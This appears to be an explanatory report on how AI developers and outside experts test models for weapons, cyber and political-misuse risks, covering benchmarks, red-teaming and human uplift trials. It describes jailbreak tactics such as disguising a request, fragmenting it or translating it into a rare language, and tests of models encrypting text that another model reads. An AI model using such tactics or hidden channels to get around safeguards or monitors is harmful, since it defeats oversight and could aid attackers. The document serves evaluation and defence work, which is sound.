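# Evaluating and testing AI models for risks to international peace and security: the role of developers and outside experts

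## What is tested, why it bears on peace and security, and how a test proceeds

General-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields of science and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer on their own. Some of these abilities could also help a person build a weapon, break into a network or deceive voters in another country. Companies that develop the most capable models therefore test for such abilities before release, sometimes with the help of outside experts and government institutes. This testing, called pre-deployment evaluation, is meant to inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

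The risks to international peace and security considered here are ways AI could contribute to armed conflict, mass-casualty attacks, hostile acts between states or the breakdown of political order. The models tested are civilian products. Armed forces also develop AI for weapons and command, and for a long time diplomats discussing AI and security focused almost entirely on these military uses.

### How civilian AI became a security question

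*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts more than ten years of intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place mainly under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons, and in 2025 the participants still disagreed over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". Civilian AI had no comparable forum. The weapons talks kept to military systems, and the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, largely left aside how civilian AI could become a weapon because military matters were outside their scope.

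Charles Ovink, an official at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), argued in an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank, that treating the civilian domain as separate had obscured dangers. His example was an experiment made public in 2022. Researchers adapted a machine-learning model that predicts toxicity, which drug developers use to avoid poisonous compounds, to propose toxic molecules. It suggested 40,000 in six hours. Someone would still have to make and deliver a substance to use it as a weapon, but the experiment showed that a peaceful tool needed little change to become a harmful one. Ovink noted that AI developers lacked the decades of contact with arms control experts that biologists and chemists had.

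UNODA and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) began a three-year project in early 2023 to close that gap, with European Union funding. Their earlier work had found that people who build civilian AI were too often unaware of how others might misuse it and unsure what they could do about it, according to UNODA's home page for the project, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*. To address this, the project promoted "responsible innovation", the practice of looking for harmful consequences while research is still under way. The UN Secretary-General had endorsed the practice in 2018, according to SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*. More than 200 experts contributed to the project through dialogues, company roundtables and university workshops. UNODA and SIPRI published a handbook for teachers and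 students in July 2025, and the project's main report followed that November.

Meanwhile, the UN Security Council held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But the UN still separates military from non-military AI. Bruun and colleagues point out that the scientific panel and the governance dialogue that the General Assembly set up in 2025 have a mandate only for non-military AI. A civilian chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent doesn't fit well into either category.

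### A map of the risks

The report *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, November 2025) sorts the risks mainly by how the harm comes about.

Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find harmful. In the political domain, for example, a fake audio recording surfaced days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, in which the pro-European candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, though researchers still debate whether the recording changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved. In the cyber domain, criminals used Anthropic's model Claude in 2025 to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. In the physical domain, armies have used DJI's commercial drones on a massive scale in Ukraine, against the company's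 stated wishes.

Accidental risks involve no malicious user. In one of the authors' scenarios, chatbots fill the internet with small errors until people trust public information less, including official statements. A large cyberattack then paralyses part of the economy, and the government struggles to calm a public that has already decided who is to blame and wants retaliation. Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole rather than from any one product. For example, if automation removes jobs quickly in many countries at once, unemployment could feed unrest and more hostile politics. Testing one model before release can reveal little about such risks, and companies' evaluations deal mostly with misuse.

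Misuse is hard to prevent because AI is a dual-use technology, and developers usually cannot just delete a capability that legitimate users also want. In arms control and export control, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Boulanin and colleagues also describe a broader sense, which covers anything with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend. The broader sense fits AI testing because only it includes election deception and extortion, which need not involve an army. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the term to large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts obtain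 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### What a small poll of experts found

Most specialists accept that people will misuse AI, but they disagree about how bad the results will be. Boulanin and colleagues asked invited experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about misuse in each domain from 0 to 5.

| Misuse of AI for | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Experts answering |
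|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes (surveillance, deception, persuasion) | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 14 |

The experts also judged whether generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, was "game-changing", meaning that it introduced new threats. Nine of 14 thought so for the cyber domain, 8 of 15 for the political and 3 of 11 for the physical. The cyber domain therefore had the highest share, though it was not the domain that worried them most.

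The gap between 14 top scores and one is too wide to be explained by mood, so it probably reflects what these fifteen experts think. Whether it holds for experts in general depends on who was invited, and the authors do not explain how they chose. Nine of the fifteen gave cyberattacks a 5, but even if they were a random sample, the share of the wider profession who would do the same could be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths. The single top score for physical attacks is also a little misleading on its own, because nine more experts gave a 4. And the question put a drone strike and an engineered virus under one heading, so we can learn very little from the answers about biological weapons in particular.

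Views also varied with background. In the discussion that followed, the authors noticed that AI specialists stressed what was new in the technology, while specialists in a given threat compared it with earlier technologies and tended to find the difference smaller. AI researchers worry that chatbots make it easier to get the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Biosecurity experts reply that such weapons were difficult and expensive for past state programmes to make, even with that knowledge. A poll cannot settle this disagreement, but measuring what a particular model adds to the abilities of a particular kind of person might narrow it.

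### An evaluation from threat model to monitoring

NIST describes the steps of such a measurement in some detail. Companies carry them out in different ways, and are supposed to repeat them during and after training. An invented, harmless example makes the logic easy to follow.

A town holds a yearly treasure hunt with a cash prize. Contestants buy a booklet of coded messages, decipher them, work out from the text where the organisers buried a box, and dig it up. A company is about to release a chatbot, and the organisers fear that people who know nothing about codes will use it to win.

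The company begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. Here the person is a novice with a laptop and a free weekend. The steps are buying the booklet, deciphering, locating and digging, and the chatbot can help only with deciphering and locating. Real threats are similar, since harm usually requires a chain of tasks and the AI model helps with some of them. Scarce materials or equipment may matter more than anything it can explain. A good threat model also includes what the novice already has, such as search engines and code-breaking websites, because the relevant risk is what the AI model adds. An experienced codebreaker would need a different threat model, since they might learn nothing from the chatbot and still use it to enter fifty hunts at once.

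The company then chooses a test. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to costlier ones if the results are worrying or unclear. The company could start with a question-set benchmark, giving the chatbot a hundred ciphers and counting the correct solutions. If the chatbot fails the simplest ones, the company may not need to test further. If it does well, the company still needs an experiment with people to find out whether a novice would do well with it. The experiment measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

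Before measuring anything, testers have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that fails when simply asked to solve a cipher may succeed if it is asked to count the letters first, given a tool for running code, or trained further on solved ciphers. A determined adversary will find these techniques sooner or later, so a test without them would understate the danger. If an adversary could put in more effort than the testers did, NIST advises allowing for the gap when interpreting the results. The gap is small for a hobbyist but may be very large for a state with a weapons programme.

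Testers take the measurement on a version of the model without its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and limits on who may use it. Suppose the company has trained its chatbot to decline questions about the treasure hunt. Testers who used that version would get only refusals and would not learn whether the chatbot can read the code. So they switch the refusals off and recruit forty novices, half with the chatbot and half with only a search engine. Eleven of the twenty with the chatbot solve the booklet, compared with four of the twenty with only a search engine. The uplift is 55% minus 20%, or 35 percentage points.

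The testers then turn the safeguards back on and check how well they hold. They do this by red-teaming, in which people (or other models) probe a system interactively for harmful abilities or weak protections. The red team might tell the chatbot that the cipher comes from a child's birthday party, enter the cipher in fragments, or translate the request into a language that was rare in the training data. NIST recommends giving the team a clear goal, an incentive to reach it and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team works on a substitute task, that task should be no harder than the real one. For instance, the organisers will not hand over this year's booklet, so the team practises on an easier one from last year. Failure on the easier booklet is reassuring, but a team that failed on a harder one might still have succeeded on the real one. Even a well-run exercise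 takes a good deal of expert time, and its quality depends on the people in it.

The company then compares its results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add protections or restrict release. Developers publish their thresholds in policies known as safety frameworks. Suppose this company set its threshold at an uplift of 25 points. The measured uplift of 35 is higher, but with only twenty people in each group the plausible range runs from roughly 7 to 63, so nobody can be certain that the model has passed the threshold. It is also not obvious why the threshold should be 25. Boulanin and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has raised the same difficulty of deciding at what point a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to develop a biological weapon.

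The company uses these findings to decide whether to release the chatbot with a filter that blocks the hunt's ciphers, offer it only to schools, or wait. NIST advises developers to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, so the company should give little weight to a filter that the red team beat in an afternoon. A clumsy filter will turn away historians who want help with coded letters along with the cheats.

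After release, the company monitors how people use the model. It watches for text from the booklet, closes the accounts of people who paste it in, and checks whether novices start winning. If they win by a route nobody had thought of, such as photographing the churchyard and asking the chatbot where the soil looks freshly dug, the threat model was incomplete and the work starts again. Monitoring and filters work only if the company runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's files for anyone to download, it can no longer enforce either, so the most important result is the one from the test without safeguards.

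### The testers

Four kinds of tester evaluate AI models. The developer knows most about how the model was made, can test it during training, and controls the first release. Hired experts bring knowledge the company lacks, such as virology or network security. Boulanin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have used outside specialists for red-teaming, while Microsoft has relied on its own staff. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test models or examine the developer's evidence. NIST values them for holding developers to account, but they depend on the access they can get. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can draw on the state's classified knowledge about weapons, which a company may not lawfully see.

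## Question sets and expert red-teaming

A company that wants a first estimate of how well its model can answer questions about viruses or nerve agents usually starts with a question-set benchmark. Writing the questions is most of the work, but the test then runs automatically, needs no laboratory and gives a score that the company can compare with those of last year's model or human experts.

### How experts build a question set

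Specialists in the field write the questions and the correct answers. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the questions usually range from university material to things that specialists know from open sources but few other people have come across. Other specialists then check each item, since an error in the answer key would lower the score of a model that answered correctly. The testers also put the questions to human experts, because a score of 50% means little unless they know what a professional would get. Since a test on how to make a weapon would be a partial guide to making one, the writers either ask about related knowledge or keep the questions private.

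The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024, took the first approach. Domain experts wrote its questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a company whose first model, Beam, anyone can download. The questions cover knowledge that a person would need before the dangerous step, or that is closely related to it, and the writers left out what they thought too sensitive to publish. The test is called a proxy because it assumes that a model which knows the related chemistry probably also knows what was left out. WMDP is now mainly of historical interest in biology, where several models match or exceed experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in scientific fields. Reflection AI still uses the chemistry part, which has 408 questions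 with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%.

### Virologists and models on the same questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published it in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no others. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a model is unlikely to answer correctly by guessing.

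*Reasoning4Sciences* reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, better than 94% of them. The experts' score understates their knowledge because the marking gives no credit for a nearly correct selection. If a question has seven statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect selection is *q*⁷. Under that assumption, someone who scores 22% gets about 81% of single statements right, and a model that scores 54% gets about 92% right. These figures are rough because real statements aren't independent, but they suggest that the marking rule exaggerates the difference in knowledge.

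Models have kept improving since o3. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In July, SecureBio issued a second version of the VCT with 279 questions, 107 of which need no image.

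The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) follows the same pattern. Its 100 questions cover laboratory work on influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, which an expert panel identified as especially worrying if misused.

| Question set | Questions | Human experts | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Downloadable models tested by Reflection AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, first version | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% | – |
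| VCT, second version, text only | 107 | 21.1% | – | best 56.4% |
| HPCT | 100 | median below 31% | 64.7% | 48.3% to 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | – | – | 58.6% to 78.2% |

The last column is probably the most important for security, since a company can't impose filters or monitoring on a model that anyone can download. All thirteen downloadable models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference on the HPCT.

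Small differences between models deserve less attention. Five of the thirteen finished within one percentage point of each other at the top of the HPCT, with Beam first. Their order means very little, because on a test of 100 questions, chance in the selection of questions can move a score near 60% by almost ten points either way. SecureBio reports much smaller margins of error, such as ±0.2 points for GPT-5.5, but it ran each test at least ten times, and margins that small can only reflect variation between runs of the same model.

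Comparing reports from different companies is harder still. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three reports and found that Google and OpenAI had both used an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions. Of the three companies, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it was also the only one that didn't give a human baseline.

A low score may also mean that the model refused to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on the HPCT, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Reflection AI counts a refusal on this test as a wrong answer, which would make Opus 4 appear to lack knowledge. This is one more reason to test without safeguards, or at least to count refusals separately.

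Testers sometimes want to measure the refusals themselves. For this purpose, SecureBio's BioTIER set has 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that a model should answer. After its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones. Beam refused 64.6% and answered 97.2%. The best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests, with the help of filters outside the model.

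### What a high score leaves open

A model may score high only because its training data included the questions and answers. This is hard to rule out for WMDP, because its questions are public. SecureBio keeps several newer sets private, including the HPCT, according to its *2025 in Review*. When a set is private, though, outsiders have to trust that the questions are good and the answer key is right.

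Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once most models score near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish a new model from the previous one. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests on biological risk had reached that point quickly, and that the VCT was an exception at the time. Models had mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023. A SecureBio researcher likewise said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that many biology tests were pretty much saturated.

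Harder questions stay useful for somewhat longer. SecureBio's World-Class Biology set has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. The average PhD-level biologist scores below 14%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Open answers are also harder to mark. Reflection AI had three AI models judge each answer by majority vote, using a list of points that a good answer must contain and errors it must avoid. The comparison with humans also sometimes rests on little data. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the SecureBio set except one, who had answered only two questions.

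Companies can also draw different conclusions from the same scores. Beam had the highest HPCT score in its group, but Reflection AI still rated the model's biological risk as "Limited". The company asks what a release adds to the danger that comparable downloadable models already pose, and it judged from several kinds of evidence that Beam added nothing material. This is a sensible question for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every developer reasons this way, models could become steadily more dangerous without any one release counting as the cause.

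The most serious objection to question sets is that answering questions about a task is different from carrying it out. Laboratory work requires practised manual skill, and a person may have to notice a problem before being able to ask about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, still described the gap between what AI can compute and what happens in a physical laboratory as a significant constraint in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

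Testers have tried to narrow the gap with tasks that a model performs on a computer, such as writing code for a laboratory robot, but scores on these tasks can also mislead. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals set a new record on a task about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. SecureBio added that the model's approach would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use in practice, which the score does not reflect. Laboratory trials with people come closer to answering the real question but cost far more.

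### Red-teaming step by step

Boulanin and colleagues say a main reason companies add red-teaming is that benchmarks reveal little about how deep a model's knowledge goes, whereas an expert can follow up on a vague answer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has run such exercises with outsiders since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

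OpenAI first decides which risks to examine, then chooses experts in those areas. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. Employees choose the initial areas because they have seen early results, and the experts then refine or add to them. Scientists need to check more than whether the model's answers are true. They also assess whether it changes how quickly, accurately or cheaply someone could carry out a dangerous task, or how much expertise that person would need.

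The company then decides which version of the model the experts will test. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities while there is still time to act on them. But this version has usually not had its final training, so it is awkward to use and experts may underestimate what the finished product can do. Testing a later version with trained refusals and some filters shows whether those protections work, but not how the whole product will behave. Only the released product has every safeguard, including monitoring and account closures, and by then users have it too. Readers therefore learn little from a report that experts "red-teamed the model" unless it specifies which version they tested.

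The experts also need instructions that describe the model, its known limits, any existing safeguards, the testing priorities and how to report their findings. OpenAI leaves the instructions open-ended when it is looking for unknown risks and makes them stricter when it wants to test a particular threat model. What the experts can do also depends on the software they use. A programming interface lets them send many requests automatically, the ordinary chat window lets them see what a customer would see, and a special platform can display several answers side by side.

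Each expert records the exchange, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. The reasons are useful because two experts may both write "high" and mean different things.

Afterwards the company turns the findings into repeatable tests. Staff first ask whether an answer breaks an existing rule or whether they need a new one. They can then use the experts' requests as models for new ones. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on the red team's requests and used a GPT-4 classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to check whether the system had refused or safely rewritten them. Red-teamers also found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, so OpenAI built tests of whether one model could encrypt a passage and another could read it. Nobody had thought to include that in a question set, and finding such surprises is probably the best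 reason to pay for experts.

Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 while OpenAI's biological filters were off. The models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits how much the models help novices, but that they may still assist experienced people, who need direction more than instructions. The scientists could sometimes weaken a refusal by presenting the request differently. When one of them asked for a series of experiments on a given set of samples, the model's plan largely matched a real but still unpublished study.

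The exercise also showed that GPT-5.5 refused more readily than the question sets had suggested. It had refused nothing on the VCT, which leaves out overtly hazardous material, but in conversation it refused so often in two of the experts' fields that they had trouble finding out how much it knew. SecureBio also found that some refusals contained part of the forbidden answer. On several computer tasks, the model produced correct results more often than it agreed to attempt the work. A program that only counted refusals would have recorded these responses as safe.

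### Hired experts, automated attackers and the public

Because twenty-two hours is little time and experts are expensive, developers also use AI models to attack AI models. Boulanin and colleagues report that, according to supporters, automated attackers produce faster and more consistent results than people. Researchers still debate whether leaving the search for harmful content to an AI system is wise.

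OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses a fixed set of hostile requests on biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by attacker models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar opponents, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacker that had played no part in training. In a second test, the attackers read each answer and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI scores this test over a set number of attempts. If the number is fifty, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the fifty. This standard is stricter than an average, and more realistic, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

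An automated attacker can repeat an attack thousands of times, but it is less useful for judging whether an answer about a virus is correct, new or important. SecureBio's scientists were there to make those judgments. Ahmad and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, with people finding new weaknesses and machines generating more examples of them.

Public exercises bring in people whom companies would be unlikely to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in 2024. The first was an online pilot with NIST, open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal endings. The thirty best scorers formed the pool for the second exercise, held in October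 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Two teams used six risk categories from a NIST document to attack office software that four companies had submitted. They also assessed whether the categories were useful.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised the third exercise, which tested AI models for bias across nine countries and their languages. A wide range of participants is an advantage in such tests, because a red team in California would probably miss an insult that is obvious to people in Jakarta. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks.

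Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events give the public some say in what counts as harm, and help small companies that could not afford a red team. These are good arguments for testing bias, bad advice and perhaps political deception this way, but they are much weaker for weapons. Most volunteers could not tell a correct answer about a pathogen from a plausible mistake, and an open competition to extract such answers would spread the information the organisers wanted to contain.

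### Nuclear knowledge and the problem of clearance

A company can hire people who know the open literature on virology, but much of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon is secret by law, so neither its staff nor most outside physicists can write a realistic test or mark the answers. Boulanin and colleagues note that companies work with governments when a benchmark requires classified knowledge. They give the example of Anthropic. Axios reported in November 2024 that the company was working with US officials to test whether its AI would share sensitive nuclear information. Its partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

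A government specialist can recognise a dangerous answer, but telling the company which sentence was dangerous may confirm a secret. The company may therefore get a verdict without the reasons, and the public has to trust that both the questions and the marking are sound. Governments face the same difficulty with classified cyber benchmarks. Boulanin and colleagues add that people who hold a clearance through their employer may not be allowed to use what they know in a red-teaming exercise.

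The partnership later produced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. A company can use it to act on the specialists' judgement without learning all the information behind it. The classifier also has to avoid flagging the students, reactor engineers and historians who make up nearly all of the people asking.

For this reason, a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations about nuclear matters are worrying, and that a classifier correctly labels 95% of the worrying conversations and 95% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 worrying conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be a real concern. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. A second check by another program takes few resources, but closing accounts or reporting users to the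 authorities would wrong a great many people.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

If a red team makes 300 attempts to get harmful help from a model and all of them fail, the result is still reasonably compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%, so it doesn't show that the model is safe. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound after *n* failures and no successes is about 3/*n*.

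The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test can't show this. If users of a popular chatbot made a million such attempts, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the red team would need about three million failures in a row. At one attempt every two minutes, SecureBio's experts could have made 660 attempts in the 22 hours they spent. If all 660 had failed, the bound would be about 0.45%.

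The calculation also understates the risk because real attackers adapt. They learn from each refusal, so the three-hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse and share it, and the success rate for that method may jump from almost zero to almost 100%. The red team's attempts are also rarely independent. If its 300 requests were thirty versions each of ten ideas, they are closer to ten independent attempts than to 300, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

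OpenAI's budget of attempts addresses part of this problem. The system card reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts in an automated test of hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, up from 96.23%. That is about one-eighteenth as many failures. But a model with a 99.79% chance of resisting each attempt would have only about a 12% chance of resisting all of a thousand independent attempts.

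A company that runs its own model can notice someone who tries a thousand times to get a harmful answer and close the account, so few attackers get that many attempts. This protection does not exist for downloadable models. With either kind of model, one harmful answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

### Whether repetition makes up for the weaknesses

Boulanin and colleagues list several weaknesses of red-teaming besides its cost and the clearance problem. OpenAI found that even the experts chosen to test GPT-4 varied in creativity, motivation and ability. Researchers have no shared standards for good red-teaming, least of all for CBRN weapons. Companies' terms of use can discourage outsiders from testing released models. Red teams also fail to foresee how people will use the models. OpenAI had prepared for people to produce malware and misleading political content with its early models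 GPT-2 and GPT-3, but then encountered racist role-play and advertisements for dubious medical products.

Ahmad and colleagues describe further drawbacks of expert red-teaming. Reading harmful material for days can distress red-teamers. Experts who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their research or business. A newly discovered weakness is also an information hazard, since it would help an attacker as much as it helps the company.

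The companies respond that red-teaming improves because they can repeat it. They find a weakness, repair it, and send the red team back to see whether the repair holds. OpenAI tested Astra against methods that had worked in earlier rounds. This is a good answer to some of the objections, because once experts' findings have become automated tests, the next round costs less and no longer depends on how well one talented person performs that day. Standards could also improve. Drawing on a workshop in December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested always testing a version without safeguards alongside the protected one, and measuring how much a tester has to change a request before the protections fail. Such figures would make it easier to compare the quality of different exercises, which is hard at present.

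Repeating red-teaming does less to fix its other weaknesses. A team that returns every few months with the same threat model will keep missing what that model leaves out, as OpenAI's testers missed the medical advertisements. CSET also points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there is none, and that people often mistake it for such a guarantee. More rounds still don't provide that guarantee, but they make people more likely to believe they have it.

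Expert red-teaming may also get harder with every round. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. GPT-5.5 has already outscored every virologist who took the VCT. Virologists may still be able to judge its answers, since recognising a good plan is easier than producing one, and their questions went well beyond the test. But few people in any field can tell a brilliant suggestion from a subtle mistake, and fewer still also have the clearance, time and willingness to do this work.

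## Experiments with people: weapons work and political persuasion

Researchers have run real versions of the treasure-hunt experiment, known as uplift trials, on biological weapons work and political persuasion. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model. People in the two groups should then be about equally able and patient, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all choose the model, and they would have done better even without it.

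In trials on weapons work, both the group with the AI model and the group without it can normally use the internet. Researchers decide in advance what counts as success, and ideally register that decision publicly, because anyone who measures twenty outcomes and picks one afterwards will usually find something that looks like uplift. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they ask for a written plan instead, or for laboratory work that takes similar skills but uses harmless materials.

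### Attack plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an early trial by RAND, a US research organisation. The trial used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

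Eight experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9, four judging its biology and four its operations. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology gets √(9 × 1) = 3 instead of 5.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written with the internet alone. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range labeled "satisfactory".

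But twelve teams are too few to rule out that the models helped a little. The individual scores give a rough 95% interval for the models' effect, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have lifted the average plan from the band labelled "untenable" to the one labelled "problematic". Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or AI finished last and third from last, although both had a model. A team skilled at getting around safeguards scored highest, but mainly because its members had read the scientific literature carefully. Its plan also did not go through the full scoring procedure, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

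The models also still had their safeguards. One refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to Google, so the trial provides little evidence of what information that model could have supplied without them. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat this study and another early experiment as guides to better research rather than as definitive. That seems right, and the models tested are now three years old.

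### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

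Participants received goals but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

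The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with AI models (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to +6.9 |
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | −8.6 to +16.9 |
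| Growing cells | +13.6 | −1.8 to +28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to +9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 | −5.2 to +17.8 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | +3.8 | −5.6 to +13.4 |

### What nine successes can show

Anyone can check the interval in the first row roughly by hand. The difference is 4/77 − 5/76, or −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a difference, is

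√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval from −8.8 to +6.1. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts, and their interval is slightly wider.

At the upper end, AI models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%. At the lower end, almost no one using them would succeed. The result is therefore compatible with AI models hindering novices, making no difference or roughly doubling their chances. With two more successes, the AI group would have done better than the other group.

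The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected, a rise in the success rate from about 19% without models to 40% with them. But the work proved much harder than they had expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Saying that the models gave "no uplift" would therefore overstate the result, because the trial would probably have missed an effect of that size.

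Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% of novices to succeed without a model and 27% with one. That gap of 15 points lies far outside the interval for the observed difference. The panel was wrong about how many people would succeed, but it may still have been right about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances. It expected a ratio of 2.25, which the trial cannot exclude, since the observed ratio is 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

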